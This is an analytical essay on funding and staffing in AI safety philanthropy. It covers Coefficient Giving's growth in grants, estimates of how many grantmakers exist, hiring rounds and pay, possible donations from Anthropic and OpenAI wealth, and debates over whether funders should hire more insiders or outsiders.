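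However, that year the team also had the new request for proposals and a faster approval process, and Coefficient Giving says better AI models had made safety experiments more informative. Any of these would have increased spending even with the same staff. Mendel was also judging the quality of his own team's grants, within months of making them and while he was recruiting. The 2025 growth is consistent with the claim that staff had been the limit, but also with the team having become more willing to spend.

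The table shows how Coefficient Giving's money and technical staff changed. The wider totals come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update Coefficient published in the second half of 2026.

| Year | Technical safety grants | Technical, security and field-building grants | People investigating technical grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Less than in 2022 | – | Three full-time and one half-time, until the three left |
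| 2022 | About $25 million | – | Karnofsky and Bergal, later Cotra |
| 2023 | About $25 million by October | – | Cotra and one new colleague |
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | About a third of the late-2025 number |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | Three in November |
| 2026 | – | More than $1 billion expected | – |

The totals differ slightly between sources, but not enough to affect the trend. Mendel put technical grants in 2024 at $40 million, while Berger's initial figure was roughly $50 million. 80,000 Hours puts funding for all of Coefficient's AI work in 2025 at more than $400 million, so the table's wider total probably leaves out some programmes.

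### A billion dollars in 2026

In March 2026 Berger was still warning that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If it had to choose, Coefficient Giving would rather build groups that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028 than spend more immediately. In May Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to make around $1 billion of AI grants. In August Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

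Coefficient Giving hoped to add about 70 people across all its causes during the year. But much of the increase in its grant spending came from larger grants. It says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was bigger than the entire technical budget of the year before.

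Coefficient also made decisions faster. It shortened investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient took 12 days to go from the first conversation to approving a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

This history suggests that AI safety funding can grow faster than funders hire. Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its commitments in a year, and it cannot have tripled its number of experienced grantmakers in that time. It still says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact, as distinct from the amount of money it gives. It expects to keep rejecting good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. It also wants to create more new organisations, which takes a lot of staff time but moves little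 money at first.

Some of the billion will also reach grantees over several years. Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years (about $23 million a year), and Redwood more than $70 million over two (about $35 million a year). Yearly commitments can therefore triple while the amount that researchers have to spend each year grows more slowly.

### The other funders

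Some of the other large donors are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Longview Philanthropy moved $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, and will move $350 million in 2026. Longview had six AI grantmakers in November 2025, and the bulletin puts its staff at 13.

The $350 million is an extrapolation. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin doubled that increase to cover the full year. If a few big grants fell in the first half, the estimate is too high.

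Macroscopic Ventures plans to increase its giving from $30 million to $100 million. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about $30 million, slightly less than in 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund gives only about $3 million. So people whose projects are too small or unusual for Coefficient may have noticed little of the growth in funding.

The bulletin's rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both sums are slightly too high because some funders give through others, so the same dollar can appear twice.

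They also leave out most public money. Britain runs a fund for alignment research with companies and other donors. The fund had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the first round received more than 800 applications and led to 60 grants.

### How many grantmakers are there?

In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full-time worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The estimate rose to perhaps 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs.

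The staff figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to 109, of whom 70 work at Coefficient. Bergal, who still works on capacity building there, wrote in 2026 that her team's 11 staff were a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 people. The bulletin's 70 probably include managers, researchers and support staff, and may include some later hires. Hazell's range seems about right for people who spend most of their time on grants, and 100 or so seems about right if the staff they depend on are included.

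Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for 2020, so the growth in the number of grantmakers worldwide is unknown. Numbers for the two dates can be compared only for particular teams, such as Coefficient's technical team.

### Dollars per grantmaker

Dividing $1.8 billion by Hazell's 30 to 60 people gives $30 million to $60 million each in 2026. Using the bulletin's count of 109 staff instead gives about $16 million each. The amount per person varies widely between funders.

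| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Longview | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

The thirtyfold gap in money per person between the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't measure how much work their staff do, because a funder that makes a few very large grants needs fewer people than one that compares dozens of small groups. The ratio also varies within Coefficient. The technical team's $157 million in 2025 came to about $52 million for each of its three investigators, while the capacity-building team gave away just over $150 million with 11 staff, or about $14 million each.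 The capacity-building team's work includes many small programmes and events, which may explain the gap. Counting only investigators also raises the technical team's figure, and some of them joined partway through the period.

A single large grant can distort an organisation's average amount granted per staff member. Without its $160 million grant to Resolution, Coefficient's 2026 average across 70 staff would fall from about $14 million to $12 million, although nearly all of them would have done the same work.

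Someone deciding whether to become a grantmaker needs to know what one more person would add, which can be far from the average. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser gives a figure of more than $30 million for a recruit's first year. That is roughly Coefficient's expected $1 billion divided by the 33 grantmakers Bergal implies. Muehlhauser does not say how he reached his figure, and the match may be a coincidence. But if his figure is an average, it will overstate what a recruit adds, because existing staff would have made the biggest and most obvious grants anyway.

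Coefficient Giving moves more money and makes more grants per employee than most philanthropies of roughly its size, according to its own comparison with those for which it could find data. A few large funders move much more money per employee, mainly by passing it to other organisations that choose the final recipients. Berger doubts that this saves much, since those organisations still employ the grantmakers.

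### Is the field really short of grantmakers for its size?

The commenter on Muehlhauser's essay who estimated the field at about 1,400 people was questioning the shortage. With 50 grantmakers, there are 28 people for each, or fewer than three organisations if a typical organisation employs ten. Many of the 1,400 also work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and some grantees only need a renewal. The commenter asked what this calculation was missing.

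A Coefficient grantmaker answered that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if they were funded. Much of a grantmaker's job is bringing these people into the field, which is slow. The sceptic was not convinced, and pointed out that if there were one grantmaker for every researcher, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do research instead.

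The sceptic is right that the ratio matters. At 28 to one, it suggests that the existing field does not need many more people to approve its budgets. The case for more grantmakers depends on how many good projects are still missing and whether grantmakers are the right people to start them. Another commenter thought there were few grantmakers compared with other fields, such as space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and assessors need specialist knowledge, but that comparison may show only that space agencies require a lot of paperwork.

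### The money from AI companies

Most of the recent calls for more grantmakers are based on money that has not yet arrived. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, the co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are worth $112 billion, KQED reports. The same pledges were worth about $38 billion in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, and their value could also fall quickly.

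Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake worth $75 billion at the flotation price. About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in its donation-matching programmes, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Early recruits could have their gifts matched three to one. The matching has been expensive enough that *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) treats it as a bill investors will have to pay.

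The other large fortune belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $220 billion in May, while Olson valued it at $130 billion in October. These figures imply that OpenAI as a whole was worth around $850 billion and $500 billion respectively, so they probably use company valuations from different dates.

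Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in an essay that these sources could lead to $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. The essay became the standard reference on the subject within weeks. Berger thinks the lower end is a reasonable rough guess. In a public discussion in July, published in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he put the philanthropic assets at perhaps $400 billion and thought donors might spend 10% of them a year, or $40 billion. He stressed that both numbers were highly uncertain and depended on the value of two companies.

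Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so $40 billion would add less than a tenth. It would be about five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. The increase would make little difference to most of philanthropy, but the AI safety field, which expects to receive less than $2 billion in 2026, could find even a small share of it hard to spend well.

### How much might reach AI safety, and when?

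Contracts prevent many Anthropic employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall. The founders are not legally required to keep their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press (republished by KQED) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he sees reasons to think this group may give faster.

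Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger in July, said that the wealthy have tended to give away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even during earlier waves of new fortunes. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Ransohoff's range. The comparison is a little unfair, because Reich's rate applies to people's whole wealth, while much of the $400 billion is already promised to charity or belongs to a foundation. If all of it were in private foundations, which usually have to pay out 5% a year, it would produce $20 billion a year.

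Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, which give donors their full tax deduction at once and let them choose the charities later, with no deadline. Berger is less concerned because these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied in Asterisk that you can tell little about individual accounts from the average, since some donors empty theirs within a few years and others leave the money there for life. A busy engineer in their thirties could easily be in the second group.

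Giving may be faster this time, because someone who believes that AI will transform the world within a few years has little reason to build a foundation that lasts for a century. Reich thought the estimates could be far too low if the new donors act on what they say they believe. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more doubtful. It recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts that this wave will also change less than people expect.

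AI safety must then compete with every other cause. Anthropic's new fund may give it very little, because the company intends to keep doing its safety research internally and use the fund for other causes, perhaps including help for workers whose jobs AI affects. The fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations, which rules out some AI policy work. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including life sciences. The bulletin's figure of $250 million for AI safety is an estimate. At least one Anthropic co-founder is about to donate to a federal savings programme for children.

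Even donors with close ties to the field have other priorities. In July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save and improve lives in poor countries, to $1 billion. GiveWell expects its own grants to approach or pass $1 billion for the year, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Animal welfare groups also hope for Anthropic money.

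If 5% of the new giving goes to AI safety, a total of $40 billion a year would give the field an extra $2 billion, more than doubling its 2026 funding. A total of $5 billion a year would add $250 million, which Coefficient could commit in a busy month. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to estimate the actual share.

These two cases have very different implications for hiring. 80,000 Hours argues that even a doubling of annual giving would create demand for dozens of new grantmakers. That is consistent with Muehlhauser's figures: if each grantmaker handles $30 million to $100 million, an extra $2 billion would require 20 to 67 of them. Fewer would be needed if donors preferred a few giant grants or gave to groups that already have good plans. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and a former Coefficient employee wrote its review, so it is not an independent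 source on the shortage.

The new donors may not want to hire grantmakers themselves. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests giving through an organisation that already has staff, such as Coefficient. Berger expects donors to follow advice from groups like his on well under half of the new money. About half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own decisions, and some of the other donors will not listen to Coefficient at all.

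Some critics would welcome that independence, but others doubt there would be much of it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum fears that donors who became rich from Anthropic shares will fund technical research that suits the company and underfund campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Hiring more grantmakers would not solve this problem if they all worked for donors with the same interests.

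A reader of Ransohoff's essay disagreed that donors have too few places to give their money. The United States has more than 1.5 million charities, most of them tiny, and $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 every year. The reader thought donors were short only of organisations that impressed people like themselves. This argument is much stronger for food banks than for AI safety, where few existing charities do the work, but funders' standards do help create the shortage they complain about.

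One response to the uncertainty is to expand early. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving believes that money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years, and that groups which grow now will be able to use later donations well. But those donations may not come. A charity that doubles its staff in 2026 in the hope of Anthropic money in 2027 could be left short of money, like the people who left their jobs for FTX grants in 2022. Unlike FTX, Anthropic is a real business with real revenue, but a fall in its share price would hurt new projects just when they needed a second grant.

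## Why do grantmaking posts stay open when many people apply?

When Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team offered Jake Mendel a job in 2024, he learned that he was the only candidate still in the running. A year later the team wanted three or four more grantmakers, and Mendel doubted that it would find enough people who met its hiring bar.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving invited applications for more than ten posts on its governance, biosecurity and related teams, with a deadline of 17 May. It extended the round by a week because too few people had applied. But it received more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that an applicant later posted under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

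Both statements can be true. The figure in the email included all applicants, even those who applied in the extra week. The round also covered very different jobs. One required fluent Mandarin and a background in Chinese politics, business or history, and another required knowledge of information security. Even with an average of about 150 applications per post, a post could easily have had only two or three plausible candidates.

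Mendel's story is weaker evidence of a shortage than it sounds, because every hiring round narrows to a few names. The story shows that the other candidates fell below the bar, but they might still have done the job well. Staff had described the same pattern a year earlier in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session about the 2023 round. One wrote that if the best one to three candidates had been unavailable, the team would often have hired nobody. While applications were still open, the technical posts had attracted only 53 applicants, and the governance posts about twice as many.

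### How the recent rounds ended

Coefficient does not seem to have published how many people it hired in either round, but its staff pages give some clues. The late-2025 advertisement for the technical team, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, gave a timetable of interviews in late January or early February and offers in February. Two grantmakers joined the team in January, before those offers were due, so they probably came through an earlier or separate search. Coefficient Giving's *Matt MacDermott* describes one as a research scientist from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, and Coefficient Giving's *Aidan Ewart* describes the other as a recent undergraduate who had held a fellowship at Anthropic.

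A third grantmaker arrived in May, which fits the timetable better. According to Coefficient Giving's *Erin Robertson*, she had founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, a field-building charity. The public record suggests that the round produced at least one of the three or four grantmakers Mendel wanted. But the team grew from three grantmakers in November to at least six by May, if nobody left.

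Less is known about the 2026 round. In a July newsletter, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had joined to lead its public policy work. It also advertised for US AI policy grantmakers, whom it had sought in the May round too, and later moved the deadline from 23 July to August. The May round may have failed to fill the policy posts, or Watney may have wanted a larger team. In August Coefficient Giving was also looking for more recruiters, including headhunters. This could be a response to disappointing rounds, but an organisation planning to add 70 people in a year would need more recruiters anyway.

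Other funders have expanded too. By one account from spring 2026, Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year. The shortage seems to have made funders grow more slowly than they wanted, without stopping them.

### The 2018 round in numbers

The best figures come from a much older Open Philanthropy hiring round for generalist research analysts. The job covered all its causes, and Open Philanthropy hoped some of the analysts would later investigate grants. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* gives the number of candidates at each stage, but not the total who applied.

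Open Philanthropy had more than 100 applicants who had very strong résumés and seemed committed to its mission. After three paid work tests, 58 stood out. It invited 17 people to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one person whose tests were so good that no trial seemed necessary. Even if all five had been among the 100 or more with the strongest résumés, about 95% of that group were not hired.

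Muehlhauser called the pool of talent strong and Open Philanthropy's ability to assess and use it weak. In most cases, the hiring team could not tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so trialists had no finished examples to copy, and training materials were missing. He suspected that several people he had turned away could excel at Open Philanthropy in future.

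In his 2026 appeal, Muehlhauser emphasized a lack of suitable people. By then the job had changed, and Coefficient had hundreds of past grants to show newcomers. Still, the 2018 round is a documented case of an employer turning away strong candidates mainly because it could not assess or train them fast enough, a problem that outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a lack of talent.

Muehlhauser also found that, of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none through cold outreach. He thought 26% of the 58 might not have applied without personal encouragement, and the same was true of seven of the 17 people invited to the trial and three of the five eventually hired. Personal encouragement therefore seems able to bring in good candidates, though these numbers are tiny.

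The tests may have exaggerated the advantage of people already in the network. Muehlhauser thought a new test, which imitated a grant investigation, might have given too much credit for knowing particular ideas.

### Who could do the job, and who wants it

Mendel says the pool is small because his team looks for people who could succeed in research, and most of them would rather do research. Those who know the field best tend to be settled in jobs they like. Some strong researchers apply but turn out to lack something else the job needs, even when they look excellent on paper.

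The earlier calculation of how few applicants meet every requirement assumed that the requirements were unrelated. In practice, someone who has spent three years in AI safety research will probably have technical knowledge, context and a network. People with every skill are therefore less rare than the calculation implies, but many of them do not apply, which adds to the shortage.

Other observers describe the same reluctance. A commenter familiar with the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that many people are willing to advise grantmakers or make grants for ten hours a week, but very few qualified people want to do it full-time. A critic of Coefficient's technical grants sent the organisation about ten names and found that many of those people did not want to give up research. Both accounts are anecdotal, and a researcher who declines one job at one funder may have reasons other than wanting to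 stay in research. The preference is also not universal, since MacDermott and Mendel both came from research.

Some people may never think of the job. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), an interview with its recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, gives the example of economists with doctorates who would probably be good at estimating cost-effectiveness but never look outside universities. Coefficient pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate, and two of its staff work full-time on finding applicants from a wider range of backgrounds.

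The job's low visibility may also put people off, but it is hard to tell whether they stay away for that reason or because they prefer doing research. A funder could test this by asking researchers why they ignored an invitation to apply.

### Why funders leave posts empty

A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal asked why Coefficient did not offer the job to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that often too few applicants meet its bar for overall fit. He said one of several reasons for the high bar is that managers have little time and could spend it on other valuable work. A reader answered that Coefficient should then hire more managers. Another suspected that some people set the bar too high because they like belonging to an elite team.

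Coefficient Giving has tried to hire more leaders. In late 2025 it advertised *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, explaining that leadership capacity was a growing constraint and that hiring people such as chiefs of staff had helped. The technical team got a chief of staff in May 2026, when the former director of operations at a biosecurity fund joined (Coefficient Giving, *Ben Bateman*). A chief of staff can take over hiring rounds and other projects but may not be able to judge a junior grantmaker's view of a research proposal, so it is unclear how many more junior grantmakers the hire lets the team take on.

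Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, stressed the damage that poor judgement can do. A manager can review a new researcher's paper before anyone outside sees it, but a grantmaker influences large sums through many small judgements about people, which a busy manager can't easily check. Funders are therefore slow to hire and to give new staff full authority. Hazell also thought Coefficient had probably hired too slowly.

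Senior approval of grants should catch some bad decisions. Coefficient now requires fewer approvals, so the investigator's judgement matters more. A funder that wants to move faster in this way has more reason to be choosy about whom it hires.

Whether to hire a doubtful candidate or leave a post empty depends on how likely the candidate is to do well and how much harm a bad hire would do. Suppose a good hire adds $3 million of value a year, the illustrative figure from the first section, and a bad one does L of damage a year. If the candidate has a 60% chance of doing well, the expected gain is 0.6 × $3 million, or $1.8 million, and the expected loss is 0.4 × L, so hiring is worthwhile if L is below $4.5 million. With a 30% chance, L would have to be below about $1.3 million.

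Coefficient Giving's May 2026 advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, reports that each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. A grantmaker could plausibly waste $1.3 million of that, but doing $4.5 million of damage would take some very bad grants or a serious scandal. The high hiring bar therefore makes sense if borderline candidates usually fail, but much less sense if most of them would turn out fine. The obvious way to find out would be to look at how funders' own borderline recruits performed, but funders have not published this.

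In the 2023 discussion, the staff member who described the steep drop in quality guessed, without much confidence, that the hiring bar had been somewhat too high. Mendel expected his team to lower it slightly in the 2025 round. He worried about "diffuse long-term negative effects" of lowering it a lot, but accepted that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

These long-term effects matter less if funders are right that they need to hurry. Coefficient tells applicants that there may be only a few years to prepare for transformative AI. If so, funders have more reason to hire a decent grantmaker now and less reason to hold out for a better team in 2030. A bad recruit could still do harm in the meantime, but waiting a year for a slightly better candidate would use up much of the time left.

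### Does the job pay enough?

Coefficient's advertised pay has risen. If pay had stayed flat while posts stayed empty, an economist would suspect that employers had created the shortage themselves. The table compares starting pay in Coefficient's late-2025 and May 2026 advertisements, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Level | Technical team, late 2025 | Governance, biosecurity and related teams, May 2026 |
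|---|---|---|
| Senior program associate | $126,000–171,000 | $152,000–189,000 |
| Associate program officer | $172,000–234,000 | $205,000–254,000 |
| Program officer | Not advertised | $225,000–280,000 |
| Senior program officer | $212,000–287,000 | $257,000–320,000 |

For the three levels that appear in both advertisements, the bottom of the salary range is about 20% higher in the later one and the top is about 10% higher. The comparison is imperfect because the teams differ. But Coefficient Giving paid extra for strong technical backgrounds in the 2025 round, and most of the 2026 posts did not require one. That should have lowered the later salaries, so the increase looks real. Arrow's model predicts such an increase in an occupation where demand keeps growing.

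AI companies still pay more. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy staff member gave this as one reason why its technical posts attracted fewer people than similar jobs at the companies. The former head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, guessed that highly competitive pay was about three times as high in technology as at nonprofits. That guess leaves out shares, which can be worth more than salary. When Anthropic went public, one millionth of the company was worth $1.5 million.

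Funders could afford to narrow the gap. Paying each of the roughly 70 people who work on AI at Coefficient an extra $100,000 a year would cost about $7 million, or 0.7% of the $1 billion it expected to give away in 2026. Mendel's team told exceptional candidates that it might pay materially more than the advertised range. Coefficient has also offered higher salaries for other work. In June 2026, a job board's copy of its advertisement *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* listed pay of $319,500 to $416,000, starting where the scale for senior program officers ended. The advertisement covers four levels, so the range may apply only to the most senior.

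One obstacle is that high pay can look like self-dealing or corruption, which makes it hard for nonprofits to offer competitive salaries, according to the commenter familiar with the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor in the same discussion was somewhat nervous about charities that pay full market wages, because an employee who could earn more elsewhere has less reason to mislead donors. The donor said this concern counted for only about 2% of the decision about where to give.

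Nobody has shown that higher pay would fill the posts. Some of the researchers who turn down grantmaking already earn less than they could at an AI company, and they may care more about the work than the pay. But a funder that believes a recruit will move $30 million in a year would risk little by offering a much higher salary for one or two posts to see who applies.

### What applicants go through

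*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous account from early 2019, describes 20 applications to organisations connected with effective altruism. None led to an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the organisations paid for some of that time in only four cases. Applying for a research analyst post at Open Philanthropy took 22 hours and ended in rejection after a work test. The applicant had repeatedly heard that the field was short of talent, but came away feeling that it needed people other than them.

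The account covers many kinds of job and predates the growth in AI safety funding, but applicants made much the same complaint in 2026. In a comment on Muehlhauser's appeal, one wrote that organisations ask everyone to apply and then reject them for lack of places. The applicant also objected to advertisements that encourage people who doubt they are suitable, and argued that employers should say so if they want candidates who have already spent 1,000 hours on AI safety.

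Coefficient's selection process is demanding. The technical round asked candidates who advanced to complete a paid work test of six to eight hours, and offered no feedback in the early stages. In Coefficient Giving's recruiting interview, Zealley defends such tests because they reveal more than an impressive résumé. Staff grade them without knowing who wrote them, and some candidates withdraw after learning what the work is like. Zealley accepts that the process takes both sides time, but says Coefficient would sometimes rather lose a candidate over this than hire without good information.

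The work test takes up only part of the time applicants spend. If each of the 1,500 applicants in May 2026 spent just two hours on the first stage, they spent 3,000 hours in total, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Most of that time was unpaid, because most applicants did not reach the later stages.

The argument for inviting everybody to apply is that employers can't tell from a résumé who will be good. Coefficient Giving made this point in its announcement and told people not to rule themselves out. Three of the five people Open Philanthropy hired in 2018 might not have applied without encouragement, which partly supports the argument. But that encouragement came from recruiters who had looked at somebody's background and thought the job might suit them, which is very different from a sentence at the bottom of an advertisement that thousands of people read.

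Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who has worked as a temporary grantmaker, was the reader who took Hazell's remark about six years' experience for a job requirement. He warned that vague appeals lead thousands of clever people to put in a lot of effort, only to learn that the funder had someone else in mind. This is the main reason he no longer urges friends who seem suitable to apply.

Muehlhauser and Hazell corrected the misunderstanding but still left readers unsure who had a realistic chance. The rejection email was clearer than the appeal about what had helped candidates stand out, but people received it only after applying. Although the advertisement listed familiarity with catastrophic risks first among the desired qualities, it added that applicants did not need to meet every criterion.

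If people like Alexander stop recommending these jobs, the complaints could make the shortage worse. Personal recommendations brought in many of the best candidates in 2018, and a vague appeal reduces some of the goodwill behind them. Publishing the number of applicants, finalists and recruits after each round, with brief notes on their backgrounds, would let people judge their own chances. In 2025, Mendel offered a smaller courtesy by letting applicants say on the form that they would rather do something else if the team had enough good candidates, in which case the team would tell them.

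### Do funders hire too many insiders?

The former CAIP head argued most fully that funders look for staff in the wrong places. In mid-2025, in the last of a seven-part series on AI governance, he examined the profiles of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The closest matches were a former head of fundraising and a few people who had held other jobs at mainstream charities. He wrote that the grantmakers had typically moved from AI safety research to field-building, and then to a funder connected with effective altruism.

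He thought this explained why funders rarely use formal criteria. For five years he had worked for an organisation that ran annual rounds of homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance, and everyone could see the final scores. A rehousing programme, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing the number of homes it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy turned down CAIP, its email mentioned doubts about the group's political skills and lobbying record but gave no scores or benchmarks.

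He had an obvious grievance, because all five funders had rejected CAIP and it had stopped operating for lack of money. He sent them a draft and asked for corrections, and he wrote that none of the corrections changed his main point. His count covers people working on AI. Longview already employed someone who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large traditional foundation, and he suggested that its AI team use that person's knowledge and contacts.

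His argument implies that funders are ignoring a large pool of candidates. He urged them to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten mainstream grantmakers, use headhunters and advertise on ordinary policy job boards. Many qualified people in Washington were looking for work after a change of government and budget cuts. A full-time grantmaker from another field could assess budgets, management and performance while part-time advisers judged the research. In 2026, one such person commented on Muehlhauser's appeal, mentioning decades of experience in grantmaking and offering to help with a training course.

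Fund managers defended their informal methods. One worried that a group scored on its number of meetings with Congress would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Another said the cost-effectiveness of AI safety projects was so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess. The former CAIP head replied that grantmakers could overrule the scores as long as they explained why.

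Formal scoring suits homelessness grants better than AI governance grants, because an assessor can count the beds and compare one shelter with another. Few people agree on what a successful AI policy paper should have achieved a year later. The former CAIP head himself thought the field offered too little feedback for grantmakers to learn from experience. The lack of feedback is also a reason to write criteria down, since grantmakers will rarely be able to spot a biased judgement from the results. The Long-Term Future Fund already scores applications from −5 to +5 and funds those above a threshold, though it does not say what earns a point.

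In 2026, an AI governance grantmaker anonymously told someone reviewing the field's staffing needs why funders prefer insiders. Funders usually have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced outsider, and the outsiders have not always worked out. The grantmaker said that drive and commitment to the mission do not depend on experience, so it is often safer to hire someone young and give them time to learn. The grantmaker also thought policy work teaches people less than one might expect, because feedback is slow and weak, and even experienced advocates disagree about which of their campaigns did any good.

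This grantmaker had started in the job early in their career, so they had a personal reason to think experience is overrated. They gave no figures on how often outsiders failed, or how often young insiders did. The point about feedback also weakens a claim Coefficient makes for itself. If advocates learn little from policy work about what succeeds, grantmakers may not have learned much from ten years of funding it either. And some useful knowledge doesn't depend on seeing final results. A former congressional aide knows whose support a bill needs and which lobbyists people trust, even without seeing whether the bill makes AI safer.

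Other critics want grantmakers with more technical expertise. The one who sent Coefficient ten names thinks most of its grantmakers lack a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, and that one more person who had it could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. Hiring from ordinary foundations would not bring in that understanding.

Recent recruits have mostly come from within AI safety. Besides MacDermott, Ewart and Robertson, Ben Goldhaber and Rohan Subramani joined Coefficient's special projects team in spring 2026. According to their Coefficient Giving profiles, Goldhaber worked for two AI safety organisations after jobs at Google and financial start-ups, and Subramani founded an AI safety research group. None of the five profiles mentions a traditional foundation. These five are not all of the new staff, but their backgrounds are consistent with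 the criticism.

Coefficient Giving has looked more widely for people with political experience. In May 2026 it wanted candidates for its US policy posts who had, for example, run or funded issue campaigns or built political coalitions. Watney came from a think tank he had helped to found and run. Coefficient still did not ask for previous work at a mainstream foundation.

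## Could the money be given well with fewer full-time grantmakers?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Palisade, Apollo and METR study AI systems, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he asked why these groups weren't fully funded if Coefficient Giving had millions sitting in an account for lack of staff.

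Alexander compared Coefficient with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes been a temporary evaluator. Its evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if grantmaking is too hard for temporary staff, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

### Muehlhauser's answers

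Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser preferred not to discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why a good one might still want money:

- It may be looking for other funders so that it depends less on Coefficient.
- It could do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient's standard requires.
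- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

He added that his team would probably spend most of the new staff time on strategy and active grantmaking, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund works almost entirely by responding to applications.

Slow reviews and long queues are signs of a staff shortage. A grantee's search for other donors is a sign of too few donors, which more grantmakers at Coefficient would not fix. The standard is a choice, and so is the plan for active grantmaking, at least in part, because the same people could work through the queue instead.

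The standard is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about idle money, because the more good is lost through delay, the weaker the case for waiting for something better. If a year's delay reduces the good that new projects would do by a tenth, giving the money to known organisations now beats waiting as long as they do more than 90% as much good per dollar as the new projects would have done without the delay. If the delay reduces it by half, a recruit who prevents the delay looks more valuable, but so does Alexander's plan, because known organisations then need to do only a little more than half as much good.

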